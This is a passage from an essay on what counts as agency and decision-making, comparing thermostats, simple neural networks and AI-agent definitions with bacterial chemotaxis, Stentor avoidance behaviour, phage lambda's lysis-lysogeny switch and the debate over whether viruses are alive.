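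That objection seems too strong, because facts can depend on a frame without being a matter of opinion. A passenger on a moving train can be at rest relative to the seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and both statements are true. The thermostat's adaptation is similar. Everyone can agree that its output changes with the temperature and its rule doesn't. The remaining question is whether the word "agency" requires a change in the output or in the rule.

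The comparison with motion also reveals a gap in the argument. Physicists can convert a speed in one frame exactly into a speed in another, and they know which quantities are the same in every frame. Abel and colleagues have no such rules yet, so they can show that people make different choices, but not that every choice is equally good. Saying that a rock's aim is "being a rock" doesn't help us predict anything new about the rock, and neither does attributing a belief to a doorstop, as Virgo and colleagues' theorem allows.

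Evidence can also outweigh some of the observer's choices. When the triangle switched balloons, the evidence favored the agent family over the device family by odds of about 700 trillion to one. An observer who began by thinking an agent a million times less likely than a device would still have concluded that the triangle was an agent. An observer who refused to consider agents that change their minds would have got it wrong. But new evidence could reveal that mistake, since a better hypothesis would predict the triangle's next moves more accurately.

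### A thermostat on a website

Suppose a visitor types a temperature into a web page, which applies the thermostat's rule and displays "on" or "off". The page does the same computation as the thermostat, but it looks like a calculator, and few people would call it an agent.

The obvious difference is that the thermostat's input comes from a real room and its output changes that room. If the visitor stands in a cold house, enters the thermometer reading every few minutes and switches the heater on or off according to the page's output, the room stays near 20 degrees. The website, the visitor and the heater together do what the thermostat did.

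The same calculation looks like an agent in one place and like a tool in another, but an observer can't create this difference by describing the website differently. The website's output either affects the temperature that someone types in next or it doesn't, and one can find out by heating the room and watching the page. The observer decides only how much of this loop to include in "the system".

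A route planner on a website compares many possible routes between two towns and displays the shortest. Most people think of it as a tool too, because it only displays directions and doesn't drive. But it does compare options, which the thermostat never did, even on the wall. Whether a system looks like an agent therefore doesn't tell us whether it compares options.

### Drawing a fixed line

Three recent proposals set a minimum that doesn't depend on how useful an observer finds the word. The first is mainly about clear communication. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, complains that AI researchers use "agent" for such different systems that they can't compare results. Bent's three requirements are:

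- The system takes actions that change its environment in a lasting and measurable way.
- It pursues goals that can adapt to its environment, through planning and action over several steps.
- It keeps and updates some representation of the state of its environment, which persists between interactions and influences its decisions.

Bent explicitly excludes simple mappings from input to output, purely reactive systems, and systems with no memory. A simple thermostat fits all three descriptions. AlphaGo's policy network would also be excluded if it ran by itself, however well it played. Bent avoids the word "agency" because of its philosophical associations and uses "agenticness" instead, so the proposal doesn't contradict anyone who says a thermostat has agency in Dennett's sense.

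A single-layer network can meet the memory requirement, as the thermostat with two switching temperatures shows. Planning is harder, but feedback lets a row of units do more than it could without it. For example, a row containing the units "either", "both" and "light" can compute the exclusive-or for the staircase light in two steps by acting as its own hidden layer. At the first step, "either" and "both" respond to the switches. At the second, "light" receives their outputs from the first step and comes on if "either" was on and "both" was off.

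With enough units and enough steps, a row like this can carry out any computation that a machine with a finite number of states can, including planning on a small map. But if nothing outside the network uses the outputs of "either" and "both", they are effectively hidden units. If the builder connects each of them to an indicator lamp for the residents, they become output units, and the network counts as having no hidden layer. It would be strange if adding two lamps changed whether the system could make a decision.

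Kagan and colleagues propose a condition that concerns how a system processes information. They divide systems into three classes:

- A Class I system reacts to its input and has no memory.
- A Class II system also has an internal state, but the rule by which it transforms its input stays fixed.
- A Class III system changes that rule as a result of its own activity.

They hold that an agent must belong to Class III, though belonging to it is not enough. In symbols, if R is the output, I the input and T the rule, then apart from random noise a Class III system follows

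Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] and Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ)

where G determines how the last output changes the rule.

They illustrated the classes with three simulations. The first was a simplified thermostat, which an outside clock, rather than the temperature, switched between two settings. The second was a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has received. The third was a memristor that also slowly adjusted its own sensitivity. They fed each one a smoothly rising and falling signal and plotted output against input. The thermostat produced two fixed lines. The ordinary memristor repeatedly traced the same loop, which is a sign of memory. The adjustable one traced a loop that gradually shifted, because its response to the same signal was changing.

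Kagan and colleagues list "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" in Class II. Engineers call any controller bang-bang if it switches fully on or fully off, so the two labels overlap. Kagan and colleagues may have meant the second label for thermostats with two switching temperatures. Either way, they place thermostats below the line.

Kagan and colleagues' equations don't clearly place a thermostat with two switching temperatures in Class II. It belongs there if we describe it as having a fixed rule and one bit of memory. But we can also describe the same device as having the rule "heat below 19 degrees" when it was last off and "heat below 21 degrees" when it was last on. Its own output then changes its rule, as the second equation requires, which puts it in Class III. Kagan and colleagues could answer that switching between two preset thresholds is too little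 to count as adaptation, but they would then need to say how much is enough. Abel and colleagues think an observer has to make that choice.

A single-layer network that keeps learning meets the condition more convincingly. One of Kagan and colleagues' examples of Class III is a learning method called Oja's rule, which can train a single unit with no hidden layer. The unit outputs the weighted sum y = w·x, then changes each weight by

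η × y × (input − y × weight)

where η sets the speed of learning. Suppose both weights are 0.5, η is 0.1, and the inputs are 1 and 0. The output is 0.5. The first weight rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.0375 and the second falls by 0.0125. If the same inputs arrive again, the output is 0.5375. The unit's activity has changed how it responds, so it can pass a test that a deep feedforward network with frozen weights fails.

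The third proposal is stricter. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) is mainly about AI assistants that stay with a person all day and must judge when to speak up, wait or act. Ferreira requires at least a partial form of five things: lasting commitments, perception of the situation, an appraisal of how much the situation matters, a choice among permitted behaviours, and feedback that can change later behaviour.

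The thermostat fails because it makes no appraisal. For Ferreira, an appraisal must draw on something beyond the present input, such as memory or the expected result of an action, and must weigh how much the situation matters instead of testing a fixed condition. A thermostat only compares the temperature with a stored number. The person who set that number has given the thermostat a very small mandate, so Ferreira calls it a "delegated system" rather than a delegated agent.

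A chatbot with no memory beyond the current conversation fails for the same reason, even though it may refuse a request or ask a question. An otherwise similar assistant narrowly passes if it remembers earlier conversations and weighs the likely effects of using a tool. Ferreira scores the two the same on everything except appraisal. Ferreira presents the theory without experiments and recognises that people may disagree about a single borderline score that decides the result.

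Ferreira doesn't discuss single-layer networks, but does classify a game-playing program that learns by playing against itself as an autonomous agent. Its behaviour depends on the state of the game and the reward it expects. The robot that learned to walk past a small reward in the hall and press a button in the pantry might also qualify. Its Q-values depend on past experience and vary by degree, so they could perhaps count as an appraisal. It is less clear that the robot has a lasting commitment, since nothing in it represents the button as a target.

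Kagan and colleagues' condition is easier for this robot to meet, because its rewards keep changing its weights. Bent would probably exclude it, since it keeps no picture of its surroundings from one step to the next and never plans. If an engineer froze its weights after training, the robot would also fail Kagan and colleagues' condition and Ferreira's requirement for feedback, though it would still walk past the small reward and press the button.

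## Do bacteria and viruses make decisions?

Biologists say that a bacterium decides when to change direction and that a virus decides whether to kill its host. Neither has a nervous system, and no engineer chose the rules they follow. But biologists have worked out much of the mechanism in each case, so we can check what happens between input and output, as we could with the thermostat.

### How a bacterium finds food

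*E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the gut, swims by turning several long filaments, each with its own rotary motor. When the motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight run. When some turn clockwise, the filaments separate and the cell tumbles, turning to a more or less random direction. The cell can't steer towards food, but it gets there because its runs last longer when the concentration of food is rising. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* describes this form of chemotaxis, or movement guided by chemicals, as a biased random walk.

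The signal travels from the cell's surface to its motors in four steps:

1. Receptors on the surface bind an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate.
2. The bound receptors make an enzyme called CheA less active.
3. CheA attaches phosphate groups to a small protein called CheY, so less CheY now carries phosphate.
4. CheY with phosphate makes the motors more likely to turn clockwise. With less of it around, the cell tumbles less often.

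Another protein, CheZ, strips the phosphate off CheY, which stops old signals from lingering.

A slower process that acts on the receptors lets the bacterium respond to whether the amount of attractant is rising. Without it, the bacterium would respond only to the current amount, and would be a reactive system much like the thermostat. An enzyme called CheR attaches methyl groups to the receptors, which makes CheA more active, and an enzyme called CheB removes these groups. CheB works faster when CheA is active. After a rise in attractant, CheA becomes less active, CheB slows down, and methyl groups build up until CheA returns to its usual activity. The number of methyl groups therefore depends on the concentration a few moments ago, which gives the bacterium a memory.

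Macnab and Koshland (1972), in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, showed that bacteria respond to changes in concentration over time. They suddenly moved bacteria from one uniform concentration of attractant to another, so a cell could not detect any difference between its front and back. A drop in concentration made the cells tumble, and a rise made them swim unusually smoothly. To react to the change, a cell must have kept some trace of the earlier concentration.

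Segall, Block and Berg (*Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis*, 1986) measured how far back in time a bacterium compares concentrations. They exposed tethered cells to brief pulses, sudden steps and gradual changes of concentration. The cells weighted the concentration over the past second positively and over the three seconds before that negatively, and responded to the difference.

A simplified version has one reading per second and subtracts the average of the three earlier readings from the latest one:

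| Concentration over four seconds, oldest first | Latest reading minus earlier average | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 11, 12, 13 | 13 − 11 = 2 | Fewer tumbles |
| 13, 13, 13, 13 | 13 − 13 = 0 | Usual rate of tumbling |
| 16, 15, 14, 13 | 13 − 15 = −2 | More tumbles |

The present concentration is 13 in every row, but the behaviour differs, so the bacterium's output isn't tied directly to its present input. (In a real cell the weighting changes smoothly, small changes may fall below a threshold, and the result only alters the chance of a tumble.)

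Segall and colleagues also tested mutants that could not add or remove methyl groups normally. These cells weighted the past second much as ordinary cells did, but they didn't make the short-term comparison. After small steps in concentration, they did not return to their usual behaviour for as long as 12 seconds. This is good evidence that methylation supplies the memory, and the mutants are much more like a thermostat than ordinary cells are. In contrast, mutants without working CheZ had a weighting that stretched back at least 40 seconds.

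None of this requires a hidden layer. The subtraction in the table is a weighted sum, with a weight of 1 for the latest reading and −⅓ for each earlier one. A single threshold unit could do it if something stored the three earlier readings.

It is harder to say whether a tumble is a decision. The bacterium combines information over time, as Gold and Shadlen's definition requires, but a tumble lasts only a fraction of a second and so commits it to very little. The bacterium also compares the present with the past rather than comparing running with tumbling, and nothing in its signalling chain represents where either would lead. *E. coli* will swim towards a modified form of aspartate that it can't use as food, because the molecule fits the same receptor. This resembles the blue-minimising robot firing at a hologram.

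### A cell with four ways to avoid trouble

*Stentor roeseli* is a trumpet-shaped, single-celled pond creature visible to the naked eye. It anchors itself to debris and beats tiny hairs called cilia to draw food towards its mouth. In 1906, the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings reported that when he aimed an irritating powder at one, it first bent away, then reversed the beat of its cilia, then contracted, and finally detached itself and left. Jennings thought it was trying one reaction after another until something brought relief.

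Researchers failed to reproduce this in 1967, and the finding fell out of favour. But Scientific American's *Can a Cell Make Decisions?* recounts that they had used a different species of *Stentor*, one that strongly prefers swimming to staying put.

Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019), in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*, tried again with the right species. The powder rarely had any effect, so they filmed the cells while releasing puffs of plastic beads in a solution of sodium azide, a poison. Few cells went through all four responses in order, and one contracted 20 times after a single puff. Taken together, though, the cells showed a clear pattern:

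- All 44 cells that detached had contracted first.
- Of those 44, 30 had also bent or changed the beat of their cilia.
- Among cells that contracted and also bent or changed their cilia, contraction came later in 40 cases out of 44.

Dexter and colleagues compared each count with 44 tosses of a fair coin, which would give about 22 heads, usually within 3 or 4. This standard is slightly odd for the first two counts, because if contraction is simply a common response, most cells will contract at some point before they detach. The third count is more convincing because it concerns which response came first.

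They also found that about half the cells still attached let go after each contraction. This is what would happen if each cell had a 50% chance of letting go every time it contracted, however often it had contracted before. According to Scientific American, nobody has replicated or explained this result.

The order of the responses seems to require memory, because the cell reacts differently when the same stimulus is repeated. Dexter and colleagues describe the cell as changing its mind. But the stimulus may not have stayed the same, because they say they could not easily separate the effect of each puff from the effect of azide building up over several puffs. A reactive cell that bent at a low dose, contracted at a higher dose and detached at the highest would show the same order of responses without memory. Rinsing the cell between puffs would help to distinguish the two explanations.

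Even if *Stentor* remembers, it needn't compare its options. A short list of responses and a marker for the next one would be enough, as long as the marker sometimes skipped or repeated an item. *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* notes that the mechanisms behind such behaviour in single cells are still mostly unclear.

### A virus with two ways to reproduce

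Phage lambda is a virus that infects *E. coli*. Outside a cell, it is a particle with a protein shell, a tail and some DNA. It makes no proteins, uses no food and goes wherever the surrounding liquid carries it. If it meets a suitable bacterium, its tail attaches and its DNA enters the cell, which starts to read the viral genes along with its own.

The infection can then go in two directions. In lysis, the cell produces many new phages and bursts. In lysogeny, the phage's DNA joins the bacterium's DNA and lies dormant, and the bacterium copies it with each division. *Decision Making by Temperate Phages* (2019) calls this a binary choice. The dormant state is stable, but damage to the cell can switch the infection to lysis.

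Two viral proteins, CI and Cro, form the switch, and each blocks production of the other. *Waddington’s Landscapes in the Bacterial World* compares the start of an infection to a race, because the cell begins by making both proteins and the first to occupy certain sites on the viral DNA stops production of the other. The phage goes dormant if CI wins and bursts the cell if Cro wins.

We can imitate the switch with two threshold units, each of which receives the other's output with a weight of −1 and has a bias of 0.5:

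CI is on if 0.5 − Cro > 0

Cro is on if 0.5 − CI > 0

When CI is on and Cro is off, CI's sum is 0.5 and Cro's is −0.5, so nothing changes. The reverse arrangement is equally stable, so the pair stores one bit, like the thermostat with two switching temperatures. Damage to the bacterium's DNA triggers a repair response that leads to the destruction of CI. Cro's sum then rises to 0.5, so Cro comes on and keeps CI off.

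Other factors influence which protein dominates, including a third viral protein, CII, and how well fed the bacterium is. But apparently identical cells in the same dish can still have different fates, and biologists long attributed this mainly to random chemical events inside them. *Determination of cell fate selection during phage lambda infection* (St-Pierre and Endy, 2008) found that cell size explained part of the variation. Smaller cells were more likely to end up carrying a dormant phage, and larger ones were more likely to burst. Some of the apparent randomness therefore came from a difference that nobody had been measuring, and the same could turn out to be true of *Stentor*'s apparently random choice.

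### Do phages vote?

Several phages often infect one bacterium, and the more there are, the more likely lysogeny becomes. In *Decision Making at a Subcellular Level Determines the Outcome of Bacteriophage Infection*, Zeng, Skinner and colleagues (2010) investigated why. They added a yellow fluorescent protein to the phages' shells so they could count the phages on each cell under a microscope. Cells on the way to bursting filled with new yellow phages, while cells on the way to lysogeny glowed red. Of 1,394 infected cells, 1,048 were clearly headed for either bursting or lysogeny. The rest recovered and grew normally or stopped growing.

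One existing idea was that the cell responds to the concentration of viral DNA, meaning the number of phages divided by the cell's size. Two phages in a long cell should then have the same effect as one phage in a cell half as long. Zeng and colleagues found that they didn't. Their data fitted a different rule, in which each phage separately takes one route or the other and the cell becomes lysogenic only if all of them take the dormant route. With m phages, the chance of lysogeny is

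pᵐ, where p = c²·⁰⁷ / (1.17²·⁰⁷ + c²·⁰⁷)

Here p is the chance that a single phage takes the dormant route, and c is the number of phages divided by the cell's length, with a typical cell counting as 1. In a cell of typical length, the formula gives these results:

| Phages in the cell | Chance that a given phage takes the dormant route | Chance that all of them do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 42% |
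| 2 | 75% | 57% |
| 3 | 88% | 67% |
| 5 | 95% | 79% |

If two phages infect a cell of twice the typical length, the concentration is the same as for one phage in a typical cell. Each phage again has a 42 per cent chance of taking the dormant route, but the chance that both do is 18 per cent.

Zeng and colleagues call this voting, and they tested a further prediction. If one phage on the lytic route is enough to burst the cell, some bursting cells should contain other phages that had started on the dormant route. In cells that later burst, the genes for establishing dormancy were often active beforehand if several phages had infected the cell, but showed no significant activity if only one had.

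Nothing in the cell counts votes, though. Lysis is the default, and a single viral genome that starts down that route can produce enough of the right proteins to trigger lysis throughout the cell. The voting rule also needs no hidden layer. If each of three phages has an input of 1 when it takes the dormant route and 0 when it doesn't, a threshold unit with weights of 1 and a bias of −2.5 turns on only when all three inputs are 1.

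Later experiments support the idea that phages in one cell can behave as separate units. *Emerging heterogeneous compartments by viruses in single bacterial cells* reports that phages can follow different routes in different parts of the same bacterium. In *Cell fate decisions emerge as phages cooperate or compete inside their host*, Trinh, Székely and colleagues (2017) found that phages cooperate on the way to lysogeny but compete for the cell's resources on the way to lysis.

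However, the two outcomes are not always exclusive. *Lysis‐lysogeny coexistence* describes cells on the lytic route in which the viral DNA had also integrated into the bacterium's DNA. If a decision means committing to one option, these infections are hard to classify as decisions because they reach both.

### Viruses that signal to each other

Other phages respond to earlier infections elsewhere. Erez, Steinberger-Levy and colleagues discovered this while testing whether infected bacteria warn each other (*Communication between viruses guides lysis-lysogeny decisions*, 2017). They infected *Bacillus* bacteria with a phage called phi3T and filtered the liquid so that only small molecules remained. When they added fresh bacteria to this liquid and infected them with the same phage, far fewer burst than in ordinary liquid.

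The cause was a peptide, a chain of six amino acids, encoded by one of the phage's genes. When the researchers added a synthetic version of the peptide, 48 per cent of the bacteria carried a dormant phage an hour after infection, compared with 18 per cent without it. They named the system arbitrium, after the Latin word for decision.

The peptide works through a viral protein called AimR. Without the peptide, AimR attaches to the phage's DNA and switches on a gene called aimX, which makes lysis more likely. When the peptide enters the cell, it binds to AimR and causes the protein to let go of the DNA. The activity of aimX then falls more than twentyfold, and lysogeny becomes more likely.

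The peptide builds up in the liquid with each round of infections. A high concentration usually means that few uninfected bacteria are left for new phages to infect. The next phage to arrive has no memory of the earlier infections, but the liquid holds a record of them, much as the position of Braitenberg's vehicle can hold a record of a lamp that has gone out. *Dormant phages communicate via arbitrium to control exit from lysogeny* (2022) reports that dormant phages also send and respond to the signal from inside their hosts, which affects when they become active again.

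But the signal can be misleading. *Arbitrium phages can manipulate each other's lysis/lysogeny decisions* (2026) reports that phages of different species produce similar peptides, so one phage's peptide can push another into dormancy early. The phage that emits the peptide benefits. The other phage's switch responds to any peptide that fits its receptor, AimR, even if the peptide is a poor guide to how many hosts remain. A choice machine could learn to discount a signal that became unreliable, whereas these phages adapt over generations, as mutation and selection change the peptide and its receptor.

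A phage's behaviour can still be described as rational. *Natural Biased Coin Encoded in the Genome Determines Cell Strategy* does this for lambda, using a model that estimates how common phages are in the environment from the number in one bacterium and the bacterium's size. When the estimate is high, the model makes lysogeny more likely. This may help explain why natural selection favoured such a rule, but it doesn't show that anything in the cell compares the consequences lysis and lysogeny would have. A reaction whose speed depends on concentration could produce the same behaviour.

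### Does the virus decide, or the infected cell?

Researchers describe the same events in different ways. *The arbitrium system controls prophage induction* calls viruses "sophisticated social agents". Abedon (2017), in *Communication between Viruses Guides Lysis–Lysogeny Decisions*, treats arbitrium as communication between infected bacteria. Golding (2011), in *Decision Making in Living Cells*, uses lambda as a simple example of how cells choose between fates.

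The virus particle outside the cell is the weakest candidate for a decision-maker. It carries the genes for CI and Cro, but it can't make either protein. It is like a printed list of a neural network's weights, which determines how the network would respond but computes nothing until the network is run.

The reasons to credit the virus are stronger once its DNA is inside the cell. Viral genes encode the switch, and two phages in the same bacterium can take different routes, so it is hard to attribute both outcomes to the bacterium as a whole. The outcomes also make more sense from the virus's side, since a bacterium gains nothing by filling with phages and bursting.

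The host's size and genes also change the odds of lysogeny. Zeng and colleagues infected mutant bacteria in which lambda has great difficulty copying its DNA. In these hosts, a single phage on the dormant route seemed to be enough for lysogeny. For three phages, this is like changing the threshold unit's bias from −2.5 to −0.5. There was no evidence that the mutation had affected the phage's switch, so the host had apparently changed the rule for combining the phages' separate outcomes.

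The host may also explain how the number of phages can affect the outcome of an infection. Harju, Guessous and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counting to two* that a second phage brings a second copy of every viral gene, so it should boost dormancy and lysis equally. Suppose that each phage leads to 10 units of a protein that favours dormancy and 10 units of one that favours lysis. Two phages then lead to 20 units of each, and the balance is the same. But suppose the bacterium has an enzyme that destroys at most 8 units of the first protein. With one phage, 2 units remain against 10, and with two phages, 12 remain against 20, so the balance moves towards dormancy. Harju and colleagues use a mathematical model to show that a simple link to the host's machinery, such as an enzyme that breaks down proteins, could produce this kind of effect.

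It therefore seems most accurate to say that the infected cell does the switching and the virus supplies most of the rule. They are a little like a computer and the chess program it runs. The program is the reason one move is played rather than another, but nothing happens until a computer runs it. The comparison overstates the virus's role in one respect, because changing the computer doesn't normally change which moves are good enough to play, while changing the host did change lambda's rule. None of this settles whether the virus is alive.

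### Is "decision" only a metaphor here?

Someone could accept all these experiments and still object to the word "decision". Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), an essay on whether all living things have agency, quotes several people who do. The theoretical biologist James DiFrisco says that talk of an organism's decisions is just shorthand for the mechanism behind its behaviour. In 2025 DiFrisco and Richard Gawne argued that the concept of biological agency either renames something biologists already study or adds a vague power that explains nothing, like the old "vital force".

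The philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes being an agent from merely behaving like one. He thinks "agency" often means only plasticity, the ability to respond differently in different circumstances. In that sense, *E. coli* has agency because it tumbles more in some conditions than in others, but calling this agency adds nothing to what we already know about the bacterium.

Their opponents include the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, who holds that all living organisms can act for reasons of their own. He doesn't think there is a fixed line between agents and everything else. The biologist Sonia Sultan, with Armin Moczek and Denis Walsh, defines biological agency as a living system's capacity to help itself persist and function by regulating itself in response to what it encounters. Sultan says this doesn't imply conscious desires or intentions, and that whether organisms have such agency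 can be tested.

Sultan's definition of agency is hard to apply to lambda. A bacterium fits it well while swimming towards food. An infected cell also regulates its activities in response to conditions, but if it takes the lytic route, it destroys itself. The bacterium can't be exercising agency in Sultan's sense when it does that, and the virus particles released don't regulate anything until they infect another cell. Perhaps the agency belongs to the whole line of viruses, but then "system" has to cover something spread over many cells and generations.

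The critics are right about much of the research on phages. The prediction that some bursting cells would contain phages on the dormant route came from a rule for combining probabilities, which can be stated without mentioning votes or decisions. The word "decision" may still have helped frame the question, because asking where the decision happens raises the possibility that it happens in each phage rather than in the cell as a whole.

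DiFrisco goes further, saying that we can test whether organisms devise their own goals only if those organisms can report their mental states. This seems too strict. The rats that pressed a lever less after their pellets had made them ill couldn't report anything, yet the experiment gave good evidence that they kept a record of what pressing produced. Biologists could look for similar evidence in simpler organisms. The bacterium that swims towards useless aspartate gives some reason to expect a negative result, but that would still be informative.

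### Are amoebas simple agents or not agents at all?

The same issue came up in a LessWrong discussion about amoebas, which are single cells but much larger and more complicated than bacteria. The original poster claimed that humans and amoebas differ only in degree, and that denying this is close to saying that humans have souls and other animals don't. If the difference is only one of degree, researchers who want to understand agency should begin with the simplest creatures that have it.

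One critic replied that agency might appear only above a certain level of complexity. If there is no threshold, the critic asked, why stop at amoebas and not discuss electrons too? The original poster was willing to consider electrons and asked where the threshold would be. Someone suggested that agency begins when a system runs an "OODA loop", a term from military theory for observing, orienting, deciding and acting. This doesn't help much in determining whether a system makes decisions, because deciding is one of the four steps.

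Another critic cared about what people would learn from amoebas more than about where agency begins. The critic argued that amoebas almost entirely lack what makes human agency interesting, such as logical inference and learning from imagined events. The critic compared studying them to studying the clay tokens that Mesopotamian accountants used, which nobody needs to do to understand digital addition. A defender of studying amoebas answered that finding out exactly what they lack would also tell us something about people.

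The view that decision-making is a matter of degree and the view that it has a threshold conflict less than they seem to, because a gradual series of changes can produce a new ability at a definite point. Adding two hidden units to a network that has none is a change in number, but it lets the network compute exclusive-or, which it couldn't do before. *E. coli* mutants without working methylation lose the ability to compare the present with the recent past. An unbroken series of small steps could connect an amoeba to a human being even if the ability to compare possible actions begins only partway along it.

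To find out which side of that point an amoeba is on, an experimenter would have to change what one of its actions leads to and see whether its behaviour changed. For example, the experimenter could let it reach food by two routes, then make the food on one route harmful while the amoeba was elsewhere. If the amoeba later avoided that route before meeting any trace of the harmful food, that would be some evidence that it had kept a record of where the route led. If it avoided the route only after encountering the food there again, a simpler link between the chemical and the movement would be enough to explain its behaviour.

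## Why are viruses often not counted as living, and does the comparison hold?

Biologists know in great detail what phage lambda does inside a bacterium, but they still disagree about whether it is alive. The comparison between viruses and systems with no hidden layer assumes that it isn't.

Many early researchers would have rejected the assumption that viruses are not alive. In the 1890s they found that material from diseased tobacco plants stayed infectious after passing through filters fine enough to hold back bacteria. As López-García and Moreira (2012) recount in *Viruses in Biology*, researchers then considered viruses candidates for the simplest form of life for several decades. In 1929 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane suggested that life might have remained in a virus stage for millions of years before the first cell. The idea that viruses were the simplest form of life lost support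 as molecular biologists worked out how they multiply.

### What a virus lacks

A bacterium has a metabolism, meaning that it extracts energy from food and uses it to grow and repair itself. It also has ribosomes, which build proteins by following the instructions in genes. A virus particle has neither, so it can't multiply until its genes get inside a cell that has both.

López-García and Moreira argue that viruses fail both of the main kinds of definition of life. The first kind requires self-maintenance, and viruses don't maintain themselves, so they have only a "borrowed life". The second kind requires self-replication and evolution. Viruses mutate and natural selection acts on the results, but they rely on cells to copy them. López-García and Moreira therefore say that cells evolve viruses, much as people evolve languages and tools. If evolving with this much help were enough, single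 genes and languages would be alive too.

The argument about self-maintenance is hard to fault, at least for the virus particle. The argument about evolution is weaker, because an orchid may need an insect to carry its pollen, yet nobody says that insects evolve orchids. López-García and Moreira could answer that the orchid's own cells still copy its DNA, but then their objection is about what does the copying, and it no longer clearly shows that viruses don't evolve.

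In 2009 the same two biologists had illustrated the dependence of viruses by imagining a sterile planet with all the physical and chemical conditions for life. If someone delivered every known kind of virus and bacterium to it, each kind separately, the virus particles would slowly decay, but some of the bacteria would probably survive and spread. Certain bacteria can live only inside other cells, but the biologists noted that even these keep some metabolism of their own.

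### Do animals depend on other life too?

The 2009 article gave ten reasons for leaving viruses off the tree of life, the diagram of how all organisms are related. It drew replies in the same journal, including Ludmir and Enquist's *Viral genomes are part of the phylogenetic tree of life* (2009). In *Reasons to include viruses in the tree of life*, Hegde, Maddur and colleagues (2009) answered that animals would not survive on their own either, because they must eat plants or other animals. Host cells are part of nature, so a virus that multiplies inside one is multiplying in nature.

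A virus relies on the cell for both the materials and the equipment to make copies of itself. A tiger would starve on the sterile planet, but when it eats a deer, its own cells turn the deer into tiger tissue.

Hegde and colleagues also compared viruses with sperm and egg cells, which can't survive and replicate unaided in nature. The comparison isn't exact, since a sperm cell uses energy to swim while a virus particle drifts. But nobody judges whether humans are alive by looking only at sperm, because humans have another stage that eats, grows and repairs itself. Viruses may have such a stage too.

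### The infected cell as the living virus

The microbiologist Patrick Forterre thinks viruses count as living. In *The Origin, Nature and Definition of Viruses (and Life)* (2017), he argues that biologists have confused the virus with its particle, the virion. He compares researchers who count virions in seawater and report the number of viruses to people who count fish eggs to find out how many fish there are.

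Forterre considers the infected cell, which he calls a virocell, to be the virus's active stage. Some phages destroy the bacterium's chromosome, often leaving only viral DNA, and redirect the cell's metabolism towards making virions. Some also build a compartment around their DNA, much like the nucleus of an animal cell, and use protein filaments to hold it in the middle of the bacterium. A virocell has ribosomes and a metabolism, so the usual reasons for not counting viruses as living don't apply to it. When the virus and the cell coexist, as when lambda is dormant, Forterre describes them as two organisms in one cell.

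López-García and Moreira call it cheating to give a virus a metabolism by counting the cell as part of it. A remora, a fish that attaches itself to sharks, is still just a remora when attached. In the same way, a virus in a cell is still just a virus.

If we ignore the shark, the remora is still a fish that breathes and digests, but if we ignore the cell, no part of the virus is doing anything. Forterre could also say that a bacterium without its own chromosome, unlike the shark, is no longer much of an organism. But the bacterium built the ribosomes and membrane that the virocell uses, so it seems odd to credit them entirely to the virus.

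Forterre himself raises a harder problem. A plasmid is a small piece of DNA that copies itself inside cells but has no particle stage, and few people would call it alive. The smallest known plasmid carries the instructions for one protein, which helps copy it. The smallest known virus carries the instructions for two, one for copying and one for the shell. If viruses are alive and plasmids aren't, a single gene for a shell makes the difference.

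Mitochondria raise a similar problem. These structures supply energy inside our cells and descend from free-living bacteria. Most biologists would say that the bacteria were alive and that mitochondria aren't, but the ancestors of mitochondria lost their independence gradually. Forterre argues that nobody could identify the point at which they stopped being alive. He concludes that any distinct biological object playing a part in the processes of life counts as living, a definition that could include a chromosome or even a protein. Viruses are alive by this definition, but it is so broad that being alive is no longer much of a distinction.

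### Applying NASA's definition

NASA's working definition of life is "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". *Vitalism and cognition in a conscious universe* points out that viruses have no metabolism but are capable of Darwinian evolution, so they seem to meet one part of the definition and fail another.

Under this definition, a virus particle isn't alive because it isn't self-sustaining. It is chemical, unlike a computer virus, and viruses evolve, unless one accepts that cells evolve them. The infected cell, or virocell, has a better claim to being alive, since its metabolism keeps it going until it bursts, and the viral genes it copies can mutate and pass to new hosts. Whether a virus is alive may therefore depend on whether the particle or the infected cell counts as the virus, which the definition doesn't specify.

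The NASA definition of life also has trouble with mules, which sustain themselves but are almost always sterile and so can't take part in evolution. *The social life of viruses* describes how Lynn Margulis and Dorion Sagan used mules to argue that metabolism is more fundamental to life than replication. In their view, a virus without a living host is just a mixture of chemicals. The NASA definition could include mules if "system" meant a whole line of organisms. But lines of viruses have also kept themselves going for a very long time, although always with the help of cells.

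Koonin and Starokadomskyy (2016, *Are viruses alive?*) call the question of whether viruses are living "effectively without substance", because the answer depends on a definition that is bound to be arbitrary. They prefer to arrange everything that replicates on a scale from selfish to cooperative. Viruses that always burst their hosts are at the selfish end, and phages that can lie dormant, such as lambda, are nearer the middle.

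Koonin told Salon (2022) that a life form needs both a store of hereditary information and a network of chemical reactions that reproduces itself, a definition that rules viruses out. He can consistently think that a definition is a matter of choice and still choose one, but this means we learn less about viruses from his answer than it appears.

### Giant viruses and a very small archaeon

Size seemed to separate viruses from cells until 2003, when researchers described Mimivirus, a giant virus that infects amoebas. Its genome is 1.2 million base pairs (the units of DNA length) long. Another giant virus, Pandoravirus, has more than 2,000 genes.

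*Eukaryogenesis* compares Mimivirus with *Rickettsia bellii*, a bacterium that can live in the same species of amoeba. Both need a host, and both have a membrane, a complex genome of similar size and genes for copying DNA. Yet biologists call the bacterium alive and have no good word for the virus. The paper suggests "undead". Much smaller viruses can also infect Mimivirus and its relatives, which then produce deformed particles. Inference's *Giant Viruses and the Tree of Life* asks how something can be ill if it isn't alive.

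I would not put much weight on the illness. López-García and Moreira reply that some stretches of DNA are parasites on individual genes, and nobody concludes that those genes are alive. The comparison with *Rickettsia* is stronger, but it leaves out that the bacterium makes its own proteins. As Inference also notes, giant viruses have some of the genes for making proteins but can't make proteins without a cell.

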